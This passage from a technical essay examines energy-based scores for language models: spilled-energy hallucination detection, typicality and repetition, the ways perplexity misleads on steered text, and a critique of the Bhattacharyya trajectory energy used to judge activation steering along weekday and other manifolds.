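By 2025 researchers were applying such energies to language models to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. *D²HScore* (2025) uses the energy of Liu and colleagues, averaged over tokens, as a baseline. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) group sampled answers by meaning and score the groups with energies computed from logits. They report better detection than with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning. *HalluField* (2025) examines how energy and entropy respond to changes in temperature. With the formula of Liu and colleagues, a constant added to every logit lowers the energy equally at all temperatures, so it would cancel from a comparison across temperatures, but it doesn't cancel from a comparison of raw energies between two different prompts.

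The free constant matters most for a method from Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026). In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* they compare two numbers from consecutive steps, the logit of the chosen token and the log-sum-exp of all the logits at the next step. They argue that the two should be equal, because both stand for the probability of the same partial text. They call the difference spilled energy and use it to detect errors. (Their two formulas for it have opposite signs. Here it is the log-sum-exp minus the logit.)

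The difference can take almost any value while the model's probabilities stay the same. If every logit is exactly a log-probability, the log-sum-exp is always zero and the spilled energy of a token is its surprisal. Suppose a second model is made from this one by working from the beginning of the text and adding the chosen token's logit at each step to every logit at the next step. Its log-sum-exp always equals the previous token's logit, so its spilled energy is zero throughout, yet the two models assign identical probabilities to every text. This example shows that the language-modelling objective does not require the two numbers to match, although Minut and colleagues maintain that it does. They acknowledge in an appendix that nothing in the architecture or the training loss forces a match.

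Spilled energy is the token score r of Blondel and colleagues with its sign reversed. If the token that ends the text contributes its negative logit, the total over a complete response is the response's surprisal minus the log-sum-exp at the prompt. The constants that training left free at later positions cancel in this total. Spilled energy can therefore give information beyond surprisal only about single tokens or parts of a response, and there it depends on those constants.

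Spilled energy may still work in practice, since the constants in real networks aren't set at random. Minut and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer scored worse than a correct one, so guessing gives 50%. Across nine benchmarks, spilled energy averaged 73% for an instruction-tuned Llama model, while the plain logit averaged 55%. Spilled energy was close to guessing on film reviews (48%) and on a test of pronoun resolution (55%). The log-sum-exp alone was even less consistent. With one way of combining tokens, it scored 98% on a question-answering benchmark and 14% on the film reviews for the same model. At 14%, wrong answers usually scored better than correct ones, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed meaning for the energy. The method works best on the few tokens that contain the answer. Elsewhere it raises false alarms, especially at punctuation and at the first words of sentences.

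There are two ways around the problem. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) trains the model so that the spare constant contributes to an energy for the whole sequence, which gives it a definite role. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, avoid the constant by using entropy, which depends only on probabilities. However, these methods are meant to detect false statements, which can be natural.

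### Why the most probable text is not typical

Surprisal has no free constant, but it too can mislead, because the sequence with the lowest energy may not be typical. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. Each head has a surprisal of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats, and each tail has −log 0.1 ≈ 2.303 nats. The run of 100 flips with the lowest energy, or total surprisal, is all heads, at 10.5 nats. A run with ten tails, the average number, has an energy of 90 × 0.105 + 10 × 2.303 ≈ 32.5 nats.

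The all-heads run is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable as any particular run with ten tails, but there are about 17 trillion runs with ten tails and only one with none. Someone who flips the coin 100 times therefore gets exactly ten tails about 13% of the time, and no tails about once in 38,000 attempts. About 97% of runs have between 4 and 16 tails, and so have energies between 19 and 46 nats. The all-heads run has the lowest energy, well below this range, so anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin.

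In information theory, the typical set is the set of sequences whose energy is close to the expected value. The expected energy per flip is the entropy, here 0.325 nats. The expected energy of a sequence grows in proportion to the number of flips, but the standard deviation of the energy grows only with the square root, so the all-heads run becomes more extreme as sequences get longer. Its energy is 3.3 standard deviations below the expected value for 100 flips and 33 below for 10,000.

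### Repetitive text and house numbers

Like the all-heads run, text produced by greedy decoding is unusually predictable. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, which need not lead to the most probable text overall. In the "Yes" and "No" example, it would start with "No". *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that, on average, 43% of the short token sequences in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

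Holtzman and colleagues (2020) helped to explain how a loop keeps going. In their illustration, which *DharmaOCR* (2026) recounts, a repeated phrase became more probable with each occurrence. A phrase that was improbable at first can thus become the most probable continuation, and each repeat has lower energy than the one before.

Later work looked for causes of repetition other than the decoding method. The 2019 measurements had already shown too much repetition in the models' individual next-token predictions. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found, across five datasets, a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and repetition in the generated text. A training method that targets repetition reduced it substantially. However, *DharmaOCR*, a paper on small models that transcribe documents, still treats repetitive loops as a failure that needs its own countermeasures.

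Image models fail in a similar way. Glow assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the same failure in several kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts a text token by token. An unknown partition function can't explain the failure, because normalizing flows such as Glow don't have one.

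A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed the same explanation as in the coin example in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Ordinary images lie in the model's typical set, which need not be where its density is highest. They therefore tested whether likelihoods were close to those of ordinary images, not just whether they were high. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases, but not all. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) also concluded that likelihood identifies unfamiliar images poorly, and recommended checking deep models against much simpler ones. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as worst when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. A loop is simple in the same sense, because a short phrase and a repeat count describe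 it completely.

### Scoring steered text by its perplexity

Researchers often check whether steering has damaged a model's writing by measuring the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model. They generate a text with steering on, then turn steering off and record the probability the model assigns to each token of that text given the tokens before it. They calculate the perplexity from the average surprisal, which is the negative log of these probabilities averaged over the text. This takes little compute, needs no human readers and works for texts of any length. It also detects obvious damage, because a string of unrelated words has a very high perplexity.

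A language model can assign high probability to unnatural text if the text is repetitive. Suppose steered text repeats a ten-token phrase twenty times. The phrase's negative log-probability is 30 nats the first time, 10 the second time, 3 the third time and 0.1 each time after that. The total is 44.7 nats for 200 tokens, or 0.22 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. An ordinary text at 2.5 nats per token has a perplexity of about 12, so a researcher who treated lower perplexity as better would prefer the repetitive text.

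The average over many steered texts shows where the fault lies. If p is the unsteered distribution over texts and q the steered one, then

average of −log p(x) over steered texts = H(q) + KL(q, p).

H(q) is the entropy of the steered distribution, which measures how varied its texts are. KL(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far steering has moved the distribution and is zero only if nothing has changed. Steering that makes a model repeat itself increases the divergence but reduces the entropy, so their sum, the energy score, can fall. If steering made the coin always land heads, the entropy over 100 flips would drop from 32.5 nats to 0 and the divergence would rise from 0 to 10.5. The energy score would improve from 32.5 to 10.5, even though steering had changed how the coin behaves.

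Repetitive text can still have high perplexity. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that perplexity and repetition rose together under strong steering. A text can repeat many words without being predictable, and a short text may end before the repeats become easy to predict. Low perplexity is misleading mainly when the unsteered model can predict the next repeat from the previous ones.

Perplexity can also be too harsh, because it rises with the change the experimenter wanted, such as polite replies from a rude model. One option is to score the polite replies under a prompt that asks for politeness, since the unsteered model may write such replies when asked. The score then measures whether the model could naturally write the text in some setting, rather than whether it would do so under the original prompt.

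The score also depends on which model computes it. Researchers sometimes use a separate model, for example when they can't read the probabilities of the one that wrote the text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that entropy scores computed this way measure the second model's uncertainty about the text, and may be biased if the two models differ in knowledge or style. The problem is more basic for naturalness, because the text should be compared with the ordinary outputs of the model that wrote it, not those of the second model.

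When the steered probabilities are available too, a researcher can estimate the divergence alone by averaging the difference between each steered text's log-probability under the steered model and under the original. For the coin that always lands heads, the estimate is 10.5 nats, compared with zero for the original coin, so the collapse no longer looks like an improvement. But the divergence measures all the changes steering makes to the model's behaviour after this prompt, including the intended one, so a fluent, polite reply can score as badly as a broken one.

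### Comparing surprisal with its expected value

A more direct remedy is to compare a text's surprisal with that of the model's own texts, and to treat very low values as suspicious along with very high ones. Meister and colleagues used this idea to build a decoding method called locally typical sampling. At each step, it ranks tokens by the distance between their surprisal and the entropy of the next-token distribution. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) defines the method as keeping the closest tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then sampling from those. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) states the condition for a token t as |−log p(t) − H(p)| ≤ ε, where ε is the allowed distance.

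Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.09 nats, and their surprisals are 0.51, 1.61, 2.30 and 2.30 nats. The second token's surprisal is closest to the entropy, so that token ranks above the most probable one. Ranking tokens this way can keep a model from always choosing the most probable token.

But local typicality doesn't guarantee a typical text. For the coin, the entropy is 0.325 nats. Heads, at 0.105, is 0.22 from the entropy, and tails, at 2.303, is almost 2 from it. If the method keeps the closest tokens until they reach a combined probability of 0.9, it keeps only heads and produces the all-heads run every time. Each flip is acceptable by itself, but the shortfall of 0.22 nats per flip adds up to 22 nats over the whole run.

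Loops cause a further difficulty if a researcher uses the same rule to score steered text. After several repeats, the unsteered model is almost certain of the next token because it is predicting from text that already loops. Its surprisal and the entropy of its prediction are then both close to zero, and so is the difference between them. The score would register the start of the loop but count every further repeat as normal.

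The expected value therefore can't come from the steered text. A researcher can instead sample, say, 1,000 continuations of the same prompt from the unsteered model, each as long as the steered text, and record their total surprisals. The steered text's score is its position in that distribution. For the coin, the average is 32.5 nats with a standard deviation of 6.6, so both the all-heads run at 10.5 and a run with twenty tails at 54.5 stand out. The looping text's 0.22 nats per token would look far too low if ordinary continuations cluster around 2.5. Villani and colleagues use a similar method to detect hallucinations, comparing the entropies along a generated answer with a reference distribution fixed in advance. The fixed reference also makes scores comparable across models. In tests on eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, their method detected hallucinations better than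 other methods that need only one pass and no access to the model's internals.

A text can have a typical total energy and still be unnatural, because a sum ignores the order of its terms. Ninety heads followed by ten tails have an energy of 32.5 nats, the same as any other arrangement of those flips. Similarly, 100 tokens of gibberish at 4.95 nats each, followed by 100 tokens of a loop at 0.05 nats each, average 2.5 nats, which could match the average for ordinary text. Checking the largest value as well as the mean, as Villani and colleagues do with entropy, would reveal some of these cases. Comparing the surprisals of shorter stretches would reveal others, including the gibberish followed by a loop. Each added check makes the score more sensitive to particular kinds of damage, but also makes it less like a single energy in which lower always means more natural.

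## How is the energy of a steered trajectory measured?

Wurgaft and colleagues score the model's distribution over possible answers, which comes earlier in the computation than the written text that surprisal scores. To calculate the trajectory energy, E_BC, they measure how far each of the fifty distributions along a steering path lies from a curve through the model's unsteered outputs, then add up the distances.

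The procedure below follows a May 2026 preprint by Wurgaft and colleagues. The code is public in the causalab library. The programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper with the same abstract.

### Averaging the ordinary answers

The experimenter first runs all 49 weekday questions without steering, each followed by "A:" on a new line. The experimenter then reduces each next-token distribution to eight probabilities, one for each day and one for "other".

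Without this last class, a badly damaged output could look normal. Suppose steering leaves 0.9% of the probability on Monday, 0.05% on each of its neighbours and 99% on tokens that aren't days. Rescaling the probabilities of the seven days to add up to 100% would give Monday 90% and its neighbours 5% each, like an ordinary answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues then average the distributions of all questions that have the same correct answer, which gives one centroid per answer. They do the same for three other tasks, which ask for a month, a letter of the alphabet or a person's age.

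| Task | Possible answers | Questions | Questions per answer | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 7 | closed loop |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 7 | closed loop |
| Letters | 24 | 48 | 2 | open |
| Ages | 91 | 909 | 9 or 10 | open |

Llama's mistakes enter the averages because the questions are grouped by their correct answer rather than by the answer Llama gives. Suppose that for six of the seven questions whose answer is Monday, Llama assigns a probability of 0.90 to Monday and 0.05 each to Sunday and Tuesday. For the seventh, it assigns 0.90 to Tuesday and 0.05 each to Monday and Wednesday. The centroid then has 0.78 on Monday and 0.17 on Tuesday, a distribution that none of the seven questions produced.

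### The distance between two distributions

To compare two distributions p and q, Wurgaft and colleagues take the square root of every probability. The squares of these roots add up to one, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius one. The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2:

d_H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible answer. The square roots give more weight to changes in small probabilities. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.01 increases its root by 0.1, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases its root by only 0.007.

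The Bhattacharyya distance starts from the overlap of the two distributions, B = Σ √(p_i q_i), and takes its negative logarithm:

d_BC(p, q) = −log B.

Multiplying out the Hellinger formula gives d_H² = ½(1 + 1 − 2B) = 1 − B, and therefore

d_BC = −log(1 − d_H²).

Both distances always give the same nearest distribution among several. For similar distributions, d_BC is almost equal to d_H². The difference grows as the overlap approaches zero, because d_H cannot exceed 1 while d_BC grows without limit. Wurgaft and colleagues chose d_BC because it belongs to the same geometry as their curve, which they fit to the square roots of the probabilities.

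A toy week shows the scale. Let the natural distribution for Monday be 0.90 on Monday and 0.05 each on Sunday and Tuesday, with the same pattern for every other day and nothing on "other". Consider a steered output with half its probability on Monday and half on Thursday. It shares only Monday with the natural Monday, so the overlap is √(0.5 × 0.90) = √0.45 ≈ 0.67 and the distance is 0.40 nats. The natural Thursday is equally far away, and the other five days are farther. By contrast, an output with 0.07 on Monday, 0.86 on Tuesday and 0.07 on Wednesday has an overlap of 0.998 with the natural Tuesday, a distance of 0.002 nats. (Whether these distances also behave like negative log-probabilities is a separate question.)

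If steering in this toy week moves a fraction r of each day's natural probability to "other", the overlap with the original distribution is √(1 − r) and the distance is −½ log(1 − r). The distance is 0.05 nats when 10% of the probability moves, 0.35 when half moves and 1.15 when 90% moves. It doesn't depend on which tokens receive the probability, so it is the same whether Llama names months or produces gibberish.

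The Bhattacharyya distance, d_BC, is also much the same whether a steered output favours an answer the model gives occasionally or one it almost never gives. If the natural Monday gave Thursday a probability of one in a thousand, the even split between Monday and Thursday would lie about 0.37 nats away. At one in a million, it would lie about 0.40 nats away. Between the same two cases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the split from the natural Monday would rise from 2.8 to 6.3 nats.

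### The curve through the ordinary answers

Steering from Monday to Tuesday has to pass through outputs between the two centroids, so the seven centroids alone would make a poor standard. In the toy week, an even split between Monday and Tuesday is 0.19 nats from the nearest centroid. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore join the centroids with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every centroid and is made of cubic pieces whose slopes and second derivatives match where they meet. The curve forms a closed loop for weekdays and months, while for letters and ages it has two ends, where the second derivative is zero. This curve is the behaviour manifold, M_y.

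The spline needs a flat space, but the square roots lie on a sphere. Taking a straight line between the roots shows what goes wrong. Halfway between the natural Monday and the natural Tuesday, the squares of the averaged roots add up to 0.71, so they don't form a probability distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by fitting the spline in a plane that touches the sphere at one point, b. To find b, they average the square roots of all the centroids and rescale the result to length one. A point x on the sphere, at an angle θ from b, goes to the plane as

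t = (θ / sin θ)(x − b cos θ), where cos θ = Σ x_i b_i.

The vector t points from b towards x, and its length is the distance from b to x along the sphere. The experimenter fits the spline to these seven vectors. Any point t on the spline then returns to the sphere as

x = b cos|t| + (t / |t|) sin|t|,

which has length one. Squaring its entries gives a distribution. The centroids return to exactly where they started.

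For the toy week, with the days evenly spaced along the spline, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday gives each of them 49.8% and all the other days together less than half a per cent. An even split between Monday and Tuesday is 0.002 nats from that point, compared with 0.19 from the nearest centroid. An even split between Monday and Thursday is about 0.40 nats from both the curve and the nearest centroid. Under the trajectory energy, splitting probability between neighbouring days therefore counts as natural, while splitting it between distant days counts as unnatural. This agrees with Goodfire's account, in which a step along the curve moves probability from one day to the next. But the result follows from joining the centroids in calendar order, and would hold even if Llama never split its probability between two days.

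The construction has a flaw when the model is very confident. Returning a point to the sphere gives it a length of one but can leave some of its entries negative. If each toy centroid put nearly all its probability on one day, the halfway point between Monday and Tuesday would have entries of about −0.09 for Sunday and Wednesday. Squaring these entries gives each of those days a probability of 0.8%, although the Monday and Tuesday centroids give them almost none. The effect is small and doesn't occur in the less confident toy week above.

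### The curve through the activations

The second curve, the activation manifold M_h, determines where the steering goes. Wurgaft and colleagues record the activation at the last token in layer 28 for every question in the task. They reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In this smaller space, they average the activations for each correct answer and fit a cubic spline through the averages, again without smoothing.

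A spline also needs a coordinate that sets the order and spacing of the points. For letters and ages, the coordinate is the position in the sequence. For weekdays and months, the averages form a rough circle in the first two principal components, and each average's angle on that circle is its coordinate, so the calendar order comes from the activations. If the weekdays were evenly spaced around the circle, they would be about 51° apart.

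Anyone repeating the weekday fit would need more prompts to use all 64 components. After PCA subtracts the average, the 49 activations can vary in at most 48 directions, and those from the 48 letter questions in at most 47. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) computed the same energy for a different steering method in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They wrote 21 versions of each weekday question, for a total of 1,029 prompts.

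In the two-dimensional grid task, where the model predicts neighbouring nouns, Wurgaft and colleagues replace the curve with a thin-plate spline. This is the smoothest surface through the averages, meaning the one that minimises bending energy, a quantity unrelated to E_BC.

They also fit both kinds of curve for a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. That network doesn't output a distribution over the car's positions, so they construct one. The logit for each position is the negative distance between the current activation and that position's average activation, divided by 0.5, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Behaviour in this experiment is therefore a function of distances between activations, so some agreement between the two geometries is built in. In the language tasks, the distributions come from the model's own remaining layers.

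### Steering along the two paths

Linear steering follows the straight line between two average activations, at fifty evenly spaced values of t. Manifold steering interpolates the coordinate instead. If u₀ and u₁ are the coordinates of the two answers and s is the function that turns a coordinate into a point on the activation curve, the path is

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁).

If the days of the week are evenly spaced with Monday at 0°, Thursday is at 154°. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the coordinate is 77°, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering takes the shorter way around a closed curve, so the path from Monday to Saturday passes through Sunday.

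The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace at each of the fifty points, or waypoints, along the path. Linear steering uses averages in the full space of 4,096 dimensions and discards the prompt's own activation entirely. Manifold steering changes only the part of the activation that lies in the 64 principal components. If h is the prompt's activation and P the matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers, the new activation is

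h_new = h + Pᵀ(π(t) − P h).

The subtraction removes the old values of the 64 components, and the addition puts in the new ones, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This formula works only if π(t) and P h are measured from the same origin. PCA software usually subtracts the average activation before reducing the dimension. If the waypoints included that subtraction and P h did not, every injected activation would be off by the same vector.

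The comparison between linear and manifold steering therefore varies both the shape of the path and the part of the activation that is replaced. In the months and ages tasks, manifold steering keeps some of the prompt-specific information in the activation, while linear steering keeps none. This might help manifold steering, because the later layers receive an activation that still fits the rest of the prompt. It might also hurt if the part left in place carries traces of the prompt's original answer.

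For weekdays and letters, the confound may be harmless. If the PCA used only the task's 49 or 48 questions, its components capture all the variation between those questions. The rest of the activation is then the same for every question, so replacing the 64 components replaces everything that differs between prompts. Oozeer and colleagues removed the difference for all tasks by restricting linear steering to the 64 components too, although their own method replaces the whole activation.

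The same injected activation can produce different outputs on different prompts, because the layers after layer 28 still attend to the earlier tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore repeat every intervention on the same 16 prompts, drawn at random from the task. For weekdays, they steer between all 42 ordered pairs of different days. With 50 waypoints per pair and 16 prompts, this takes 33,600 runs for each method. For tasks with more answers, they draw 50 pairs at random.

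### Adding up the distances

Each run yields a distribution over the answers and "other". Its distance from the behaviour curve is the distance to the nearest point on it:

d_BC(p, M_y) = the smallest value of d_BC(p, q) over all distributions q on the curve.

Oozeer and colleagues find this point by computing the curve at 500 places and taking the smallest of the 500 distances. For a trajectory γ, which gives the distribution γ(t) at each t from 0 to 1, Wurgaft and colleagues define the energy as

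E_BC(γ) = ∫₀¹ d_BC(γ(t), M_y) dt.

The energy is calculated for each prompt, averaged over the 16 prompts to get one number for each pair of answers, and reported as a mean and standard error over the pairs. For the plotted trajectories, the 16 distributions are averaged first, which can change the distance. Suppose that at some waypoint half the prompts give the natural Monday of the toy week and the other half give the natural Thursday. Every output has a distance of zero, but their average has an overlap of 1/√2 with either day and a distance of 0.35 nats. A plotted trajectory may therefore leave the curve where none of the individual trajectories does, so the distance visible in a plot isn't the one used to calculate the energy.

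The energy can also be nonzero at the ends of the path. At t = 0, the intervention injects the average activation for Monday, while the behaviour curve passes through the average output for Monday. Because the remaining layers are nonlinear, they don't generally turn the average of several activations into the average of the corresponding outputs.

Because the integral runs over t, the energy depends on how many waypoints fall in an unnatural region. The order of the waypoints doesn't matter. Suppose an output stays close to a natural Monday for most of the path, passes through the even split with Thursday for five waypoints, and then stays close to a natural Thursday. Those five waypoints contribute 5 × 0.40 = 2 nats to the sum over all fifty. If the output stays at the even split for 25 waypoints, they contribute 10 nats. An output that jumped from one natural day to the other between two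 waypoints would contribute nothing, so teleportation raises the energy only to the extent that the model passes through odd mixtures on the way.

### A sum or an average?

The integral is the average distance over the path. But in the appendix, Wurgaft and colleagues describe summing the distances at the fifty waypoints without dividing by fifty, which gives a number about fifty times the integral.

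A crossfade in the toy week shows the difference. Let the output at t be a mixture of the natural Monday with weight 1 − t and the natural Thursday with weight t. These two distributions have no day in common, so the overlap with Monday is √(1 − t) and the distance is −½ log(1 − t). This applies to the first half of the path, and the second half mirrors it with Thursday. Measured against the seven centroids, the integral is

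−∫ log(1 − t) dt from 0 to ½ = ½(1 − log 2) ≈ 0.153 nats.

The sum over fifty evenly spaced waypoints is 7.5 nats.

The reported energies make sense only as sums over waypoints. Wurgaft and colleagues report an energy of 13.49 for linear steering in the ages task. If this were an average distance, the typical overlap between the steered outputs and the nearest ordinary ones would be e^−13.49, or about one in 720,000. Treating it as a sum gives an average distance of 0.27 nats per waypoint and a typical overlap of 76%. The weekday energies, also treated as sums, are 0.93 for linear steering and 0.34 for manifold steering, which average about 0.019 and 0.007 nats per waypoint. Both averages are much closer to the 0.002 nats for the slightly altered Tuesday in the toy week than to the 0.40 for the even split between Monday and Thursday.

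If two methods both use fifty waypoints, the ratio between their energies is the same whether the energy is summed or averaged over the waypoints. The size of a sum, however, depends on the number of waypoints. Using a hundred on the same path would roughly double it, although the outputs would be no less natural. A researcher who wants to compare experiments should therefore divide by the number of waypoints or report that number along with the energy.

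Oozeer and colleagues report a weekday energy of 0.10 for linear steering, using fifty waypoints, 16 prompts and the same kind of behaviour curve as Wurgaft and colleagues. They define E_BC as the integral but also call it cumulative, and they don't say whether they divided by fifty. If they did, the sum is about 5, more than five times the 0.93 that Wurgaft and colleagues report. If they didn't, the average distance is only 0.002 nats, about a ninth of Wurgaft and colleagues' average. The two papers also use different prompts and linear interventions, so the reading that brings their results closer together isn't necessarily the right one.

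## Is the trajectory energy really a negative log-density?

Wurgaft and colleagues introduce their energy with the relation E ∝ −log p and describe the unsteered outputs as tracing a low-energy region of behaviour space. They also call E_BC a "tractable proxy" for distance from the model's natural outputs. This claim is weaker, because such a proxy needn't measure how much rarer one output is than another.

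The model contains no density over output distributions against which to check the trajectory energy. The 49 weekday questions give only 49 points in a seven-dimensional space, since the eight probabilities must add up to one. Turning these points into a density requires choosing which questions to use and how much to smooth between the points. E_BC makes both choices implicitly, through the curve and the distance formula.

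### The density that E_BC implies

If d_BC were a negative log-density up to a constant, the density of an output p would be

density(p) ∝ exp(−d_BC(p, M_y)) = the overlap of p with the nearest point on the curve.

In the toy week, the natural Monday has 0.90 on Monday and 0.05 on each neighbouring day. An even split between Monday and Thursday has an overlap of 0.67 with that distribution, so it would then be two-thirds as dense as the natural Monday. An output with 90% of its probability on words that aren't days would still be about a third as dense as the natural Monday.

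A density this flat is incompatible with a narrow low-energy region. On the sphere of square roots, an output 18° from the curve has an overlap of 0.95, so the density there would be only 5% lower than on the curve. But in seven dimensions the volume around a curve grows with roughly the sixth power of the distance, so the region within 18° is about 64 times as large as the region within 9°. Nearly all ordinary outputs would therefore lie far from the curve that is supposed to represent them.

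Multiplying the distance by a constant k corrects this. The density becomes the overlap raised to the power k, and at k = 100 the density at the even split is less than 10⁻¹⁷ times the density at the natural Monday. The constant has the same role as 1/T in a Boltzmann machine, but the definition of E_BC doesn't set its value.

Every point on the curve has a distance of zero, so the density implied by the energy is the same all along the curve, whatever the value of k. Yet Goodfire describes the weekday outputs as seven clusters, which suggests that the stretches between them are emptier. Suppose that, of 10,000 unsteered outputs, 1,000 fall in a region around the natural Monday and 10 fall in a region of equal volume around the halfway point between Monday and Tuesday. E_BC gives the centres of both regions the same energy, but the first region is a hundred times as dense, so their negative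 log-densities would differ by log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The direction of a departure from the curve doesn't affect the score either. An output with 0.81 on Monday and 0.095 on each neighbour lies 0.008 nats from the natural Monday. So does an output that keeps the natural proportions but moves 1.7% of the probability to "other". The two outputs would get the same score even if Llama spread probability across neighbouring days on many questions and hardly ever moved it to "other", or the reverse.

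### Densities change with the coordinates

Even a perfect estimate of the density would depend on how a researcher writes the outputs down, because a density is probability per unit of volume and volume depends on that choice. For example, if p is the probability an output gives to "other", and all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally common across a large set of questions, then the density of p is 1 everywhere. In terms of s = √p, the same outputs have a density of 2s, because a small step ds covers a range of 2s·ds in p. This density is 0.2 at p = 0.01 and 1.8 at p = 0.81, a ninefold difference between two outputs that have the same density in terms of p.

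For whole outputs, moving from the probabilities to the sphere of square roots changes the energy by a term that involves all eight probabilities:

E_√p = E_p − ½ Σ log p_i + constant.

The extra term comes from the Jacobian, the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume at each point. This term depends mostly on very small probabilities. Consider two outputs that both give Sunday and Tuesday a probability of 0.05 each. The first gives five other answers 0.001 each, the second gives those five 0.0001 each, and both give Monday the rest. The outputs are only 0.001 nats apart in Bhattacharyya distance, but the change of coordinates alters the ratio of their densities by a factor of about 316.

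Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turned this into a general objection that applies even to a perfect density model. They argue that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detection method should give the same results under any invertible description of the same objects. Density scores fail this requirement because, under mild conditions, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can give the points almost any chosen densities, including ones that completely reverse their ranking. Another change spreads the data evenly over a cube, where neither density nor typicality can single out any point.

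In one of their examples, a few white pixels stand out among thousands of nearly black ones. The white pixels are almost identical, so they occupy a tiny volume and have as high a density as the black ones. Something similar could happen with steering. If a rare kind of unsteered failure always gave almost the same output, that output would have a high density and count as natural.

Surprisal avoids the Jacobian because a text has a probability rather than a density, though Le Lan and Dinh point out that choices such as tokenization raise a similar problem. The Bhattacharyya distance avoids it too, because its value is the same in p or √p coordinates. But a distance doesn't specify a volume measure, so interpreting it as a log-density requires choosing one.

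The effect can be large in practice. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, converted twenty CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. The log-density changed by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the photograph. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and house-number images in Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) was 1.07 bits per dimension. Changing the colour encoding could therefore reverse which of two images is rated more likely in some cases.

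Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, partly defend using densities. They prove that ranking inputs by density is the best possible way to detect unfamiliar ones if those are spread evenly over the chosen space. Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to guessing where abnormal cases will appear. An even spread is a poor guess for steered outputs, because a crossfade between two days follows one narrow path and a damaged output may put most of its probability on "other".

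A researcher can make the guess explicit by dividing the natural density by a background density, which describes the outputs to be distinguished from natural ones. Le Lan and Dinh favour such ratios because the Jacobian from a change of coordinates appears in both densities and cancels. For steering, the background could be the outputs produced by random activation changes of the same size as the steering change. Dauncey and colleagues warn that the usual ways of building a background can bring back the dependence on coordinates. Their method measures how strongly an input would change the density model's parameters, which doesn't depend on the coordinates.

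Using square roots is still defensible because equal small steps in √p are about equally hard to detect by sampling answers from the model, which isn't true of equal steps in p. Deep Manifold, a newsletter that promotes a rival theory of neural geometry, objects in *Single Token Geometry 04* that the choice is convenient but doesn't follow from the network's computation. That is correct, but the same is true of most other distances between output distributions.

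### What the curve leaves out

The curve passes through averages, and individual outputs don't have to lie near their average. In the earlier example of seven questions whose answer is Monday, Llama gives the natural Monday output for six and gets the seventh wrong. The six correct outputs lie 0.024 nats from the resulting centroid and a little over 0.01 nats from the nearest part of the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues' steered weekday outputs average about 0.007 nats per waypoint under manifold steering and 0.019 under linear steering. An ordinary correct answer could therefore score worse than a steered one.

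Manifold steering may have an advantage on E_BC because it injects points from a curve through average activations. If these points produce close to average outputs, the steered outputs will lie closer to the behaviour curve than real outputs do. That would make them unusually regular, like the run of coin flips with no tails, but E_BC always scores outputs closer to the curve as more natural.

Natural uncertainty causes a larger problem. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B weekday sums and sorted them into four groups by the number of days added (1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20). Each group has its own circle of weekdays, and together the circles form a shape like a bent cylinder. When the researchers steered around the first three circles, the days still changed in order, but the entropy of the outputs was higher for each successive group.

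Suppose that, for a hard sum in the toy week, the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to Monday, 0.20 each to Sunday and Tuesday, and 0.025 to each of the other four days. This output is about 0.14 nats from the curve for easy sums, seven times the average distance under linear steering. It would score as highly unnatural even if the model produced it without steering. A curve fitted to easy and hard sums together would run between their circles and fit neither group well.

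The main weekday experiment uses steps of one to seven days, so it doesn't mix such different sums, but its curve still defines "natural" by a narrow set of questions. A surface with the day as one coordinate and uncertainty as the other would include the hard sums. It would also give a low energy to a steered output that was as uncertain about an easy sum as the model normally is about a hard one. This is a fault only if "natural" means similar to the model's outputs for similar questions.

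The "other" class also hides differences. Suppose the unsteered model gives 4% of its probability to "The", as the start of a full sentence, and steering moves all of this to "banana". The Bhattacharyya distance over the whole vocabulary is 0.04 nats, twice the average under linear steering. Over the eight classes it is zero, because both words count as "other". Merging classes can never increase the distance between two outputs, so it can only make steering look more natural.

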